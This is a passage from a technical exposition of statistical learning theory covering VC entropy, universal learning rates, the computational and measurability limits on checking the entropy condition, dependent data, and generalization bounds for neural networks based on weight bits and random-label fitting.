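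No dimension of this kind determines the universal property, but van Handel found a combinatorial test for it. Call an infinite sequence of sets σ-independent if, for every way of choosing "inside" or "outside" for each set, some point satisfies all the choices. Van Handel proved that D tends to 0 for every P exactly when the class contains no σ-independent sequence, assuming a standard input space and a class with a countable subclass that approximates every function at each input. Any class of sets of whole numbers passes the test, because a σ-independent sequence needs a different point for each of uncountably many combinations of choices, and there are only countably many whole numbers.

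For an example of a class that fails, let each input be an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, and let the i-th function return the i-th entry. Any choice of values for the functions is an input, so the sets on which they equal 1 are σ-independent. If the entries are fair coin flips, then for any n there is almost surely some position at which all n sampled sequences have a 1. The corresponding function has frequency 1 and probability 1/2, so D is 1/2 at every sample size. *Uniform Convergence Beyond Glivenko-Cantelli* (2025) puts countable classes in this form and considers when all the means can be estimated simultaneously even though D does not tend to 0. In this example, if we know that the entries are fair coin flips, we can correctly estimate every mean as 1/2, even though some sample frequencies are off by 1/2.

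For the classes in van Handel's theorem, the universal property is also equivalent to having a finite ε-cover for every P and every ε. The class of finite subsets of the interval has such covers too, but it lacks the countable subclass that the theorem requires. Van Handel also showed that D tends to 0 for classes with the universal property even if the examples are dependent, as long as they come from a stationary ergodic process, whose long-run averages match its probabilities.

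### Learning rates when the distribution is fixed

The difference between universal and uniform guarantees also affects how fast a learner's error can fall. If a class has M functions and at least one is perfect, the early bound for finite classes shows that ERM returns an imperfect one with probability at most M(1 − κ)ⁿ, where κ is the smallest positive population error. For a fixed P, the error therefore falls exponentially. But if P can change with n, κ can equal 1/n, and an imperfect function then fits the whole sample with probability about 0.37. The worst-case error over all P is therefore of order 1/n.

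In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) determined the best possible rates for each fixed P when the class contains functions with error arbitrarily close to 0. Apart from trivial classes, the only possible rates are e⁻ⁿ, 1/n and arbitrarily slow. The constants may depend on P.

The rate depends on which infinite trees the class has. In a Littlestone tree, each branching point has an input and two branches, labelled 0 and 1, and for every finite path some function in the class fits all the labels along it. A class with no infinite Littlestone tree has rate e⁻ⁿ. A VCL tree is similar, but each branching point has a group of inputs, with one branch for every labelling of the group, and the groups grow with depth. A class with an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree has rate 1/n, and a class with an infinite VCL tree requires arbitrarily slow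 rates. The class of all subsets of the whole numbers has an infinite VCL tree, so every learner is as slow under some distributions as ERM was above.

In other cases ERM converges slowly although a better rule converges quickly. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, give an example with inputs in blocks of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each function is 1 on at least half of one block and 0 elsewhere. The correct label is always 0, and P is uniform within each block. While the sample contains at most half of a block, ERM may return the function that is 1 on the rest of it, with error at least half the block's probability. If P assigns probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to a sequence of blocks whose sizes grow fast enough, this error falls as slowly as we like. The set of inputs is countable, so the entropy condition holds for every such P.

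A better rule predicts 0 everywhere until an example labelled 1 appears. That example identifies the block and leaves only finitely many functions, so ERM over these has an exponential rate. If label 1 has probability q, the chance that none of n examples has it is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is also exponentially small.

Hanneke and Xu found four possible rates for ERM with the least favourable choice among minimisers: e⁻ⁿ for finite classes, 1/n or (ln n)/n for infinite classes with finite VC dimension, and arbitrarily slow or worse for classes with infinite VC dimension. The logarithm appears, for example, when each classifier labels a single whole number 1 and all others 0, and every true label is 0. If the data are drawn from m equally likely numbers, seeing them all takes about m ln m draws. Until then, ERM may choose the classifier that labels an unseen number 1, which has error 1/m. At n = m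 ln m, that error is about (ln n)/n.

With noisy labels, a learner's error is compared with that of the best function in the class. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (Hanneke and Xu, 2025) determines the rates for ERM, and *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) determines those for the best learner.

| Class | One rate for all P | ERM, each P | Best learner, each P |
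|---|---|---|---|
| Finite, at least three functions | 1/√n | e⁻ⁿ | e⁻ⁿ |
| Infinite, finite VC dimension | 1/√n | Faster than 1/√n | Near-exponential or faster than 1/√n |
| Infinite VC dimension | None | Arbitrarily slow or worse | Near-exponential, faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slow |

"Faster than 1/√n" means that √n times the excess error tends to 0 for each P, though possibly very slowly. A near-exponential rate can be e^(−ψ(n)) for any ψ that grows more slowly than n, but not e⁻ⁿ itself. Infinite trees again determine the best learner's rate.

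H(n) depends on the distribution of the inputs but not on the labels, which suggests a guarantee for a fixed input distribution and arbitrary labels. Devale, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Agnostic Marginal-Nonuniform Learning*, find that the rate in this setting is 1/√n exactly when the VC dimension is finite, as in the uniform theory, and arbitrarily slow otherwise. Fixing the input distribution does not improve on 1/√n even for two functions, because where the functions disagree, the label can be 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/√n or 1/2 − 1/√n, and n examples are not enough to distinguish these cases reliably.

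If the learner's error may be up to 1 + λ times the lowest error in the class, for some fixed λ between 0 and 1, the rates improve to e⁻ⁿ for finite classes and 1/n for infinite classes with finite VC dimension. In an example by Devale and colleagues, the best spam filter in a class errs on 1% of messages. With λ = 0.1, the guaranteed error is at most 1.1% plus a term of order 1/n, instead of 1% plus a term of order 1/√n.

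## Why the condition is hard to verify

For thresholds and half-planes, a formula for the pattern count shows that the VC entropy condition holds. Most classes have no such formula, and the distribution P is usually unknown, so a learner would have to judge the condition from data. But the condition concerns the limit of infinite sample size, which a finite data set cannot determine.

### What one sample can show

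One sample gives a good estimate of H(n) at its own size. Let Z = log₂ N be the random entropy in bits. Boucheron and colleagues proved that Z falls t or more below its mean with probability at most exp(−t²/(2 E Z)). Setting this equal to δ and solving for E Z gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E Z ≤ Z + a + √(a² + 2aZ), where a = ln(1/δ).

For thresholds with 10,000 distinct inputs, Z is 13.3 bits. At 95% confidence, E Z is at most 25.7 bits, or 17.8 nats, so H(n)/n is at most 0.0018 nats (the true value is 0.0009). Since H(n)/n never increases with n, the entropy rate c is also at most 0.0018. This bound requires no assumption about P. For the class of all subsets of the whole numbers, if a sample of 10,000 contains 138 different numbers, H(n)/n is below 0.012 at the same confidence level.

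Fan's *Gaussian martingale inequality applies to random functions and maxima of empirical processes* (2017) gives a later inequality that uses the variance in place of the mean, and lists VC entropies among its applications. In the whole-number example with pₖ proportional to 1/k², Z has a variance of about 57 and a mean of 138. But the general form of Fan's inequality also has a term that grows with √n, and at n = 10,000 this term outweighs the gain from the smaller variance for all deviations above one bit.

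A positive upper bound on c, however small, does not prove that c, the limiting VC entropy per example, is zero. For the class of finite subsets of the interval, c is 0 if every input is 0, but it is a millionth of ln 2 if each input has a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn uniformly from the interval and is otherwise 0. About 99% of samples of 10,000 examples from the second distribution contain only zeros, so no test can reliably distinguish the two distributions at that sample size.

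A sample cannot show that c is positive either. The same class has rate ln 2 under the uniform distribution on the interval, but rate 0 if P is uniform on a trillion equally spaced points, because repeats become common as the sample grows. Only about one in 20,000 samples of ten thousand draws from these points contains a repeat. When there are no repeats, the class shatters the sample, just as it does under the uniform distribution on the interval.

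This example resembles practice, because a computer stores each input with a fixed number of bits. Only finitely many inputs are then possible, so every class satisfies the entropy condition. But 64 bits allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ inputs, so knowing that the condition holds doesn't help a learner with 10,000 examples. The learner needs to know whether H(n)/n is small at n = 10,000, and it can find that out from one sample.

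### An error bound computed from the sample

Boucheron and colleagues turned this into a bound on population error that uses only the data. With probability greater than 1 − δ, every function f in the class satisfies

R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + √(6 ln N / n) + 5 √(ln(2/δ) / n),

where N is the pattern count on the sample actually drawn.

The proof starts from a one-sided inequality of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which bounds the probability of a gap above ε by E N₂ₙ exp(−nε²). N₂ₙ is at most the product of the pattern counts on two independent halves, so ln E N₂ₙ is at most 2 ln E N. The comparison between annealed entropy and VC entropy then gives 2 ln E N ≤ 2.89 H(n), which the proof rounds up to 3H(n). Finally, the concentration bound shows that H(n) is at most 2 ln N + 2t, except with probability e^(−t/2). Substituting this gives the 6 ln N under the first root. (Vapnik's own version of the starting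 inequality has a factor of 4 that the proof leaves out, but the constant 5 has enough slack to absorb it at any usual confidence level.)

For thresholds at n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, ln N is 9.21, so the two added terms are 0.074 and 0.096. A threshold that makes no mistakes on the sample therefore has a population error of at most 0.170. More than half of this bound comes from the confidence term, which would appear even for a class with a single function.

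Newer tools give a tighter bound from the same count. At slightly higher confidence, the bound on E Z gives H(n) ≤ 19.1. The random-signs bound with centred losses then gives E D ≤ 0.063, and McDiarmid's inequality adds 0.014, for a total of about 0.076.

The 1999 paper also uses its bound to choose between classes. The learner numbers the classes k = 1, 2, … and picks the one with the lowest sum of empirical error and penalty

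√(6 ln Nₖ / n) + 6 √((ln(2/δ) + 2 ln k) / n),

where Nₖ is the pattern count of class k. Suppose the inputs are 10,000 points in the plane, class 1 consists of thresholds on the first coordinate and class 2 of half-planes. The penalties are 0.190 and 0.240, so the learner chooses the half-planes only if they reduce the empirical error by more than 0.05. This requires counting the patterns of both classes, which is easy here because each has a formula.

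### The cost of counting patterns

For half-spaces, testing whether the class can produce a particular labelling is a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly. We look for weights w and an intercept b such that w·x + b is at least 1 at every point with label 1 and at most −1 at every other point. To count the patterns, we can add the points one by one and, for each pattern so far, test both labels of the new point. This takes at most 2nN programmes, which is far below 2ⁿ if N is small. For 1,000 points in the plane, the method solves about 665 million programmes.

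The formula for half-spaces avoids this work, but it requires points in general position, and exact counting is hard for special positions. Suppose each edge of a graph, between vertices u and v, is represented by the vector with 1 at u, −1 at v and 0 elsewhere. A linear classifier without intercept labels this vector by whether w_u exceeds w_v. If no two weights are equal, the labels point every edge towards the vertex with the larger weight, which never creates a cycle. Every orientation of the graph without cycles arises this way. A triangle has six such orientations out of eight. Nathan Linial proved in 1986 that counting these orientations for arbitrary graphs is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

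It is hard to test whether a small neural network can produce even one given labelling. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest considered a network with two hidden units, each a half-space, and an output unit that returns 1 when both hidden units do. Every point labelled 1 must lie in both half-spaces, while every point labelled 0 must lie outside at least one. If we knew which half-space excludes each point labelled 0, we could find the half-spaces with two linear programmes. But m such points can be assigned in 2ᵐ ways, and Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether any assignment works is NP-complete.

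Their proof encodes a colouring problem. Given some subsets of the numbers from 1 to m, we must colour each number red or blue so that no subset has only one colour. Give the origin label 1 and each unit vector eᵢ label 0. For each subset, add the sum of its unit vectors with label 1. The colour of i records which half-space excludes eᵢ. Suppose that one half-space, w·x + b ≥ 0, excluded all the unit vectors of a subset with s elements. Then wᵢ + b < 0 for each of them, and adding these inequalities gives

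Σ wᵢ + sb < 0.

The origin lies in the half-space, so b ≥ 0, and therefore Σ wᵢ + b < 0 too. The half-space would then exclude the sum, which contradicts the sum's label of 1. So a network that fits the labels gives a valid colouring. Conversely, given a valid colouring, take a half-space with intercept 1/2, weight −1 on the red numbers and weight m on the blue ones. It excludes every red unit vector and none of the points with label 1. Swapping the colours gives the other half-space.

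This result shows that ERM is hard for such networks, but not that the entropy condition is hard to verify. Each pattern the network produces combines two half-space patterns, so the number of network patterns is at most the square of the number of half-space patterns, and the network's entropy is at most twice that of half-spaces. Half-spaces in any fixed dimension have sublinear entropy for every P, so the network does too. The number of patterns is often easy to bound from above even when it is too hard to compute exactly.

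However, no general method can decide whether the condition holds, even if P is known. Pestov's countable class, which contains for each k the unions of fewer than √k of k equal pieces of the interval, has entropy rate ln 2 under the uniform distribution. Any computer program defines a subclass that keeps the unions for a given k only if the program is still running after k steps. If the program halts, only finitely many sets remain and the entropy rate is 0; otherwise it is ln 2. An algorithm that decided the entropy condition for every class would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

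### Computing the VC dimension

A finite VC dimension implies the condition for every P, but the dimension can also be hard to compute. Suppose a finite class is given as a table with a row for each function and a column for each input. Shattering d inputs requires at least 2ᵈ functions, so a class of M functions has dimension at most log₂ M, and we need only check sets of up to that size. For 1,000 functions on 1,000 inputs, this still means checking about 3 × 10²¹ sets of nine inputs.

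Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 1996 that the problem is complete for the class LOGNP, in which a solution takes only about (log n)² bits to write down. It is therefore probably easier than NP-complete problems, but it still has no known polynomial-time algorithm. Approximating the answer is also hard. For any class with at least two functions, always answering 1 is correct to within a factor of log₂ M. In 2023 Pasin Manurangsi proved, under hardness assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP, that no polynomial-time algorithm improves on this by more than a constant factor.

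Most classes are far too large to write out as a table. If a short circuit instead computes the value of each function at each input, the question becomes whether there is a set of inputs of a given size such that for every labelling there is a function that produces it. Marcus Schaefer proved in 1999 that this problem is complete for the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. NP is the first level, and each level after it adds one more alternation between "there is" and "for every".

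A finite class of M functions still satisfies the entropy condition, because H(n) is at most ln M, which does not grow with n. The hardness limits how small a guarantee one can compute at a given sample size.

A finite VC dimension is no longer enough for learnability when learners must be computable functions. Kattermann and Krapp (2026) study this setting in *Recursively Enumerably Representable Classes and Computable Versions of the Fundamental Theorem*. Researchers have recovered similar theorems with an effective VC dimension, which is at most k if a program can find, for any k + 1 inputs, a labelling that the class cannot produce.

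### Fitting random labels instead of counting

Rademacher averages, which appeared in the shorter proof of uniform convergence, measure richness without a pattern count. Subtract 1/2 from each loss, so that it becomes ±1/2, and let

A = E sup (1/n) Σ σᵢ (Lᵢ(f) − 1/2).

The term for the i-th example is 1/2 in two cases: if f is wrong and σᵢ is +1, or if f is right and σᵢ is −1. So if we reverse the labels of the examples with sign +1, the sum becomes 1/2 minus the error of f on the new labels. These new labels are fair coin flips, so

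A = 1/2 − E(lowest training error on coin-flip labels).

It follows from the earlier results on coin-flip labels that A tends to 0 exactly when the entropy rate is zero.

To estimate A, we replace the labels with coin flips and run ERM. *Sharper convergence bounds of Monte Carlo Rademacher Averages through Self-Bounding functions* (Pellegrina, 2021) gives the standard guarantees for this estimate. If we average over k sets of coin flips on one sample, the result falls ε or more below its expected value over coin flips with probability at most exp(−2knε²). A second bound, of the same kind as the one for the random entropy, relates that expected value to its average over all samples.

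On 10,000 inputs, the best threshold agrees with about 50.8% of the coin flips, so A is 0.008. The table compares the resulting guarantees with those from counting, again for thresholds with 10,000 examples and 95% confidence.

| Method | What the learner computes | Bound on R(f) − Rₙ(f) |
|---|---|---|
| Bound of Boucheron and colleagues | Pattern count | 0.170 |
| Entropy estimate with random signs | Pattern count | 0.076 |
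| Coin-flip labels, once | One run of ERM | 0.068 |
| Coin-flip labels, ten times | Ten runs of ERM | 0.046 |

Pellegrina's own inequalities reduce the number of runs needed by using the largest average squared value that any function has on the sample. This does not help here, because a loss of ±1/2 always squares to 1/4, but it does with uncentred losses if every function in the class errs rarely.

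The method depends on finding the true minimum. This is NP-hard for the three-unit network, so the method is computationally difficult, as counting is. If a training algorithm stops at a poor fit, the class looks less rich than it is, and the bound may be false. This error is more dangerous than a loose upper bound on N, which is still valid.

### Measuring an effective VC dimension

Vapnik, Esther Levin and Yann LeCun proposed a related experiment in *Measuring the VC-Dimension of a Learning Machine* (1994). They measured the largest difference between a classifier's error rates on two half-samples and used it to infer a VC dimension h.

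The design uses ordinary training to find that largest difference. Draw 2n labelled examples, split them into halves, reverse the labels in the second half and train on everything together. If a function has error rates e₁ and e₂ on the original halves, its error on the combined set is (e₁ + 1 − e₂)/2. Minimising this error maximises e₂ − e₁. The experimenter repeats the procedure at several sample sizes, averages the differences and finds the h for which the curve Φ(n/h) fits them best. The curve is 1 for n/h below 1/2, where the class can shatter all 2n points if they are suitably placed. Beyond that, with τ = n/h,

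Φ(τ) = 0.16 · (ln(2τ) + 1)/(τ − 0.149) · [1 + √(1 + 1.2 (τ − 0.149)/(ln(2τ) + 1))].

The curve's shape comes from the theoretical bounds. Vapnik, Levin and LeCun chose the constants 0.16 and 1.2 to fit measurements on linear classifiers, and 0.149 to make the curve start at 1. At ten examples per unit of VC dimension, the predicted difference is 0.19.

The method assumes that the curve is the same for all classes, but thresholds are a counterexample. With coin-flip labels, the difference e₂ − e₁ changes by ±1/n each time the threshold passes one of the 2n points, so it follows a random walk. Its largest value averages 0.31 for n = 10 and 0.108 for n = 100. Fitting the curve to these values gives h of about 2.3 and 3.5, although the VC dimension of thresholds is 1. This may be partly because exact ERM finds larger differences than the training procedure used to obtain the constants.

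In 2000, Xuhui Shao, Vladimir Cherkassky and William Li found that random variation between samples could make the estimates inaccurate. They replaced the uniform design, which uses equal numbers of repetitions at each sample size, with one that concentrates repetitions at the most informative sizes. In 2011, Daniel McDonald, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Schervish pointed out that nobody had bounded the estimate's error, so the estimate could not support a guarantee about population error. They supplied such a bound, but it still takes the curve as given.

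The experiment has a more basic limitation as a test of the entropy condition, because it fits a curve that presupposes a finite VC dimension, and a class can have sublinear entropy even when its dimension is infinite. Even if the fitted h kept rising with n for such a class, this would not establish that the dimension is infinite, because h also rises for thresholds, whose dimension is finite.

### When the gap has no probability

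Showing that H(n)/n tends to 0 does not guarantee convergence unless certain events are measurable. For the chain of initial segments described earlier, H(n) is at most ln(n + 1), so H(n)/n tends to 0, yet D is always 1.

Mark Durst and Richard Dudley built this class on the unit interval by assuming the continuum hypothesis, which states that every uncountable set of real numbers is as large as the set of all real numbers. Pestov describes a variant by Blumer and colleagues that adds the whole interval to the class. If the correct label is always 1, a rule that returns the smallest segment containing the sample has empirical error 0 and population error 1. A rule that tries the whole interval first also fits every sample, but it learns the class.

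The proof with a second sample fails for this class because the event that one input precedes another is not measurable. Let x and y be two randomly drawn inputs. For any fixed y, only countably many x precede it, and every countable set has probability 0, so x precedes y with probability 0. For any fixed x, all but countably many y come after it, so x precedes y with probability 1. If the event "x precedes y" were measurable, averaging over y would give it probability 0 and averaging over x would give it probability 1, which is a contradiction.

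Pestov weakened the assumption behind such examples from the continuum hypothesis to Martin's axiom, and asked whether a class with these properties exists without extra assumptions. Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues (2026), in *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One*, showed that ERM can fail in this way under the standard axioms alone. Instead of countable segments, they use an increasing chain of sets of probability 0. The chain is long enough that its union Y does not have probability 0, and they choose P so that every measurable set containing Y has probability 1. They add the empty set and the whole interval to the class. The class has VC dimension 1 because, for any two of its sets, one contains the other.

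Their rule returns the first set in the chain that contains all the sample points with label 1. If every label is 1 and the sample lies in Y, this set has probability 0, so the error is 1. Samples of this kind have outer probability 1, meaning that every measurable event containing them all has probability 1. This is weaker than the rule failing with probability 1, since the set of such samples may not be measurable. Campos and colleagues leave open whether some other rule learns the class.

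Krapp and Wirth (2024), in *Measurability in the Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning*, identify where the standard proof needs measurability. They call a class well-behaved if each of its functions is measurable and, from some sample size onwards, D and the gap D′ between two samples are also measurable. The proof uses the measurability of D and D′ when it bounds the expected value of D by that of D′. The converse, that a class with infinite VC dimension is not learnable, needs only the individual functions to be measurable. Most classes in applications are well-behaved. A sufficient condition is that every function in the class is a pointwise limit of functions from a single countable subclass. Krapp and Wirth also prove learnability for a family of classes that includes binary classification networks with common activation functions such as ReLU and the sigmoid.

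Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, weakens the measurability requirement for the one-sided proof, where some function in the class gives the correct labels. The bad event, that some function has an error at least ε/2 higher on the second sample than on the first, need only differ from a measurable event by a set of probability 0. Gupta shows that this holds whenever a function's value depends measurably on its parameters and the input together, and both range over standard spaces such as lists of real numbers. The initial segments have no such description, because the order itself is not measurable.

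Gupta also gives a class that meets only the weaker condition. It is built from a set A of real numbers that is the image of a measurable function but is not a Borel set (one that can be built from intervals in countably many steps). The class contains the zero function and, for each a in A, the function that is 1 at a and 0 elsewhere. The correct label is always 0. For one training point x and one second-sample point y, some function in the class is right at x and wrong at y exactly when y is in A and differs from x. This event is not Borel, but it has a well-defined probability under every P.

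Computers have checked Gupta's main results in Lean, the language Sonoda and colleagues used for the random-signs proof. Gupta's theorem states that finite VC dimension implies learnability, and does not cover the entropy condition for a fixed P. *AI4SLT* (2026) formalises empirical processes, the general theory of gaps such as D.

In practice, measurability is the least serious of these obstacles, because a computer can represent only countably many functions and the supremum of countably many measurable quantities is measurable.

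### Dependent data

Dependence between examples is a more practical concern. Measurements over time are rarely independent, but the concentration bounds and the proofs that use a second sample assume independence. A common weaker assumption is that the data come from a stationary ergodic process, for which the frequency of any fixed event converges to its probability.

Andrew Nobel showed by a counterexample in 1995 that the entropy condition is not sufficient for uniform convergence under this assumption. Rotation of a circle gives a simple example. Choose the first point uniformly on a circle of circumference 1, and obtain each later point by moving an irrational distance α round the circle. Let the class contain every finite set of the form {x, x + α, x + 2α, ..., x + kα}. Each such set contains either no sample points or a run of consecutive ones, so a sample of n points has at most n(n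 + 1)/2 + 1 patterns and the entropy grows like 2 ln n. But the sample is itself a set in the class and has probability 0, so D is 1 at every sample size.

The same class causes no trouble when the sample points are independent and uniform, because almost surely no set in it contains more than one of them, so D is 1/n. The shuffle fails for the rotation because some set in the class contains the first half of the sample and none of the second half, but no set would separate the halves this way after a random reordering of the 2n points.

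The failure does not depend on the class being uncountable. We can make the class countable by restricting x to rational numbers and replacing each point of an m-point set with a tiny interval, keeping the total length at most 1/m. If the intervals shrink fast enough, the pattern count still grows no faster than about n³, and D is still 1.

By contrast, Terrence Adams and Nobel proved in 2010 that uniform convergence holds under every stationary ergodic process for any countable class of Borel sets with finite VC dimension. (The countable class of intervals must therefore have infinite VC dimension.) Their proof uses no second sample and no probability inequalities.

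The theorem of Adams and Nobel guarantees convergence but gives no rate, and no general rate is possible even for one set. Consider a process with two states that switches with probability one in a million at each step. Each state has probability 1/2, but in 99% of samples of 10,000 steps the process never switches, so the observed frequency of either state is 0 or 1. A learner who wants an error bound from such data must also know how quickly the dependence fades. If it fades fast enough, the learner can use a method Bin Yu published in 1994, which divides the data into blocks separated by gaps and treats the blocks as nearly independent. The effective sample size is then closer to the number of blocks than to the number of observations.

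## The condition applied to neural networks

A neural network with a fixed architecture defines a class of functions, one for each setting of its weights. With the usual activation functions, the VC dimension of this class is finite, so its entropy rate is zero for every P. But H(n)/n may still be close to ln 2 at the number of examples used in training, so it is more useful to know how large n must be for H(n)/n to become small.

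### Real weights and 16-bit weights

The most common activation function, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, studied activation functions of this kind, which consist of a few straight pieces. If d(W, L) is the largest VC dimension of such a network with W weights and L layers, then for some constants c and C

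c · WL log(W/L) ≤ d(W, L) ≤ C · WL log W.

The VC dimension can therefore be much larger than the number of weights. The proof of the lower bound arranges the inputs in rows and stores the labels of each row in the binary digits of a single weight. The first layer selects the weight for the input's row, and later layers extract its digits in blocks until they reach the one that holds the input's label. Deeper networks can extract more digits, which explains the factor L.

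For the upper bound, Bartlett and colleagues fix the inputs and vary the weights. As long as every unit stays on the same straight piece for every input, the output is a polynomial in the weights. Counting the regions where this holds, layer by layer, and the signs that the polynomials can take gives for ReLU networks

G(n) ≤ L̄W ln(4eLn), for n ≥ L̄W.

Here L̄ is an average depth between 1 and L, which is larger when more of the weights are near the input. For five layers of equal size it is 3.

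Other activation functions can behave much worse. The sine classifiers form a network with a single weight, and their entropy rate can be ln 2. But if a computer stores that weight in 16 bits, only 65,536 of these classifiers exist. In general, a network with W weights of 16 bits can compute at most 2^(16W) functions, whatever its architecture. Hence

H(n) ≤ 16W ln 2 ≈ 11.1 W

for every n and every P.

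### How many examples per weight

For a binary classifier and independent examples, this limit depends only on the number of examples per weight. The table uses two ratios from the training of language models, where the examples are tokens (words or parts of words). The lower ratio, about 20 tokens per weight, gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation, according to the scaling law that Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) adopt in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. The higher ratio, 1,875, comes from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, which Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, cite as typical of recent practice.

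| Examples per weight | H(n)/n at most | Random-signs bound on E D | Union bound on D | Population error if the network makes no training errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55 | 2.1 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 1,875 | 0.006 | 0.22 | 0.054 | 0.006 |

At 20 examples per weight, the limit on H(n)/n is not far below its maximum of 0.69, and neither bound on the gap guarantees better performance than guessing. At 1,875 examples per weight, the random-signs bound is about 0.22. The union bound is a quarter of that because the 2^(16W) functions are fixed before sampling, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them directly. The last column uses the early bound for finite classes, M(1 − κ)ⁿ with M = 2^(16W).

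Counting bits also gives a tighter bound here than the formula for real weights. For a network with a million weights in five equal layers, the real-weight formula bounds G(n)/n by 0.041 at 1,875 examples per weight, about seven times the bound from counting bits. At 20 examples per weight, it gives 3.1, which is uninformative because G(n)/n never exceeds ln 2.

### Networks that grow with the data

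In practice, people train larger networks when they have more data, so the class changes with n. H(n)/n need not fall in that case, and an entropy rate for each fixed network does not settle what happens. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, give an extreme example, a ReLU network with 2n + d weights that can fit any labels on any n distinct inputs with d coordinates. It computes

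Σ wⱼ max(a·x − bⱼ, 0),

where the sum has n terms. To fit a sample, choose a so that the products a·x all differ, sort the inputs by this product, and place one threshold bⱼ just below each. The output at the first input then depends only on w₁, the output at the second only on w₁ and w₂, and so on. We can therefore set the wⱼ one after another to produce any outputs we like. Each of these networks has zero entropy rate, but if we use the n-th network with n examples, the entropy is n ln 2 every time.

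*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) extends the definition of uniform convergence to such sequences, calling a sequence of classes *structural Glivenko–Cantelli* if E D tends to 0 when the class, the distribution and the sample size all change together. The entropy condition extends in the same way, with Hₙ denoting the VC entropy of the class used with n examples. The random-signs bound holds at each sample size separately, so E D tends to 0 if Hₙ(n)/n does. Conversely, suppose that Hₙ(n)/n exceeds some c > 0 for infinitely many n. For these n, the random entropy cannot exceed n ln 2, so it must be above cn/2 on at least a fixed share of samples. On those samples the class shatters at least a fixed fraction of the points, so E D stays above a positive constant for these n.

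With 16-bit weights, the condition therefore holds if the number of weights grows more slowly than the number of examples. Compute-optimal training instead keeps about 20 examples per weight, so the bound from counting bits stays at about 0.55 however large the model and its training set become.

### Random labels as a measurement of entropy

The limit from counting bits may be far above the true entropy, but an experiment can bound the entropy from below. Suppose training succeeds in fitting a share p of the 2ⁿ binary labellings of a sample. Each labelling that a network fits is one of its patterns, so N is at least p × 2ⁿ, and

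ln N ≥ n ln 2 − ln(1/p).

Half-planes, which have three weights, produce 32 of the 64 labellings of six points in general position, so p is 1/2 and ln N is only ln 2 below its maximum. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that linear classifiers with any number of weights W produce exactly half the labellings of 2W points in general position.

Even a small p gives nearly the maximum entropy when n is large. If p were below 5%, an attempt to fit randomly chosen labels would succeed less than 5% of the time. A single success therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that ln N is within 3 of n ln 2. With 50,000 examples, this puts the random entropy per example above 0.693.

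Zhang and colleagues ran this test on standard image classifiers. They replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten categories, with random ones and trained the networks with the same settings. Training time increased by only a small constant factor. The table gives their results without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

| Network | Weights | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after training on true labels |
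|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 76.07% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 50.51% |

After training on random labels, the networks had a test accuracy of about 10%, the same as guessing. They also fitted images of pure noise. With weight decay, Inception still fitted random labels but AlexNet did not.

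On ImageNet, with over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. This imperfect fit also implies a high entropy. Each pattern matches at least 95.2% of the labels in only a tiny share of all possible labellings, so the network must be able to produce very many patterns to fit a typical labelling this well. Counting the labellings that differ from a given pattern on at most 4.8% of the images shows that ln N is at least 6.4 per image, or 92% of the maximum, ln 1,000.

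Zhang and colleagues concluded that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity cannot explain why these networks predict well. They were right about the full class at this sample size. If a binary classifier fits almost every random labelling, E D is at least 0.25 by the random-signs argument, whatever the true labels are, so a guarantee based on D for the whole class can never fall below 25%. However, each network was fixed and, given far more data, would eventually fail to fit most random labellings, so the experiment does not show that the entropy condition fails.

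### Bits memorised per weight

Morris and colleagues measured when this happens for small language models. They trained transformers with 100,000 to 20 million weights on sequences of 64 tokens, drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains 704 bits of information, none of which can be inferred from the other sequences. They defined the number of bits memorised as how much shorter the shortest code for the data becomes when the decoder can use the trained model. As the data set grew, this number rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

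This too is a lower bound on the richness of a class. A predictor fixed in advance saves k bits on random data with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, because the probabilities it gives to all possible data sets add up to 1. With M predictors, the probability that any of them saves k bits is at most M · 2⁻ᵏ. So a training procedure that regularly saves k bits must choose from roughly 2ᵏ predictors or more. A model with W weights therefore has at least about 2^(3.6W) predictors that differ on the data, compared with the 2^(16W) that its 16-bit weights allow. Most of the extra bits stored nothing when 32-bit weights replaced 16-bit ones, since the average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

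We cannot replace 16 with 3.6 in an error bound, because gradient descent may miss better fits, which would make the measured capacity too low. Measured capacity also varies between settings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 to 0.83 bits per weight for transformers trained on random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tests adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a trained model, and finds 2.00 bits per weight on one model. On several other models, the measurement for the largest data set was zero because training was too short to bring any sequence below 704 bits.

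### Nagarajan and Kolter's example

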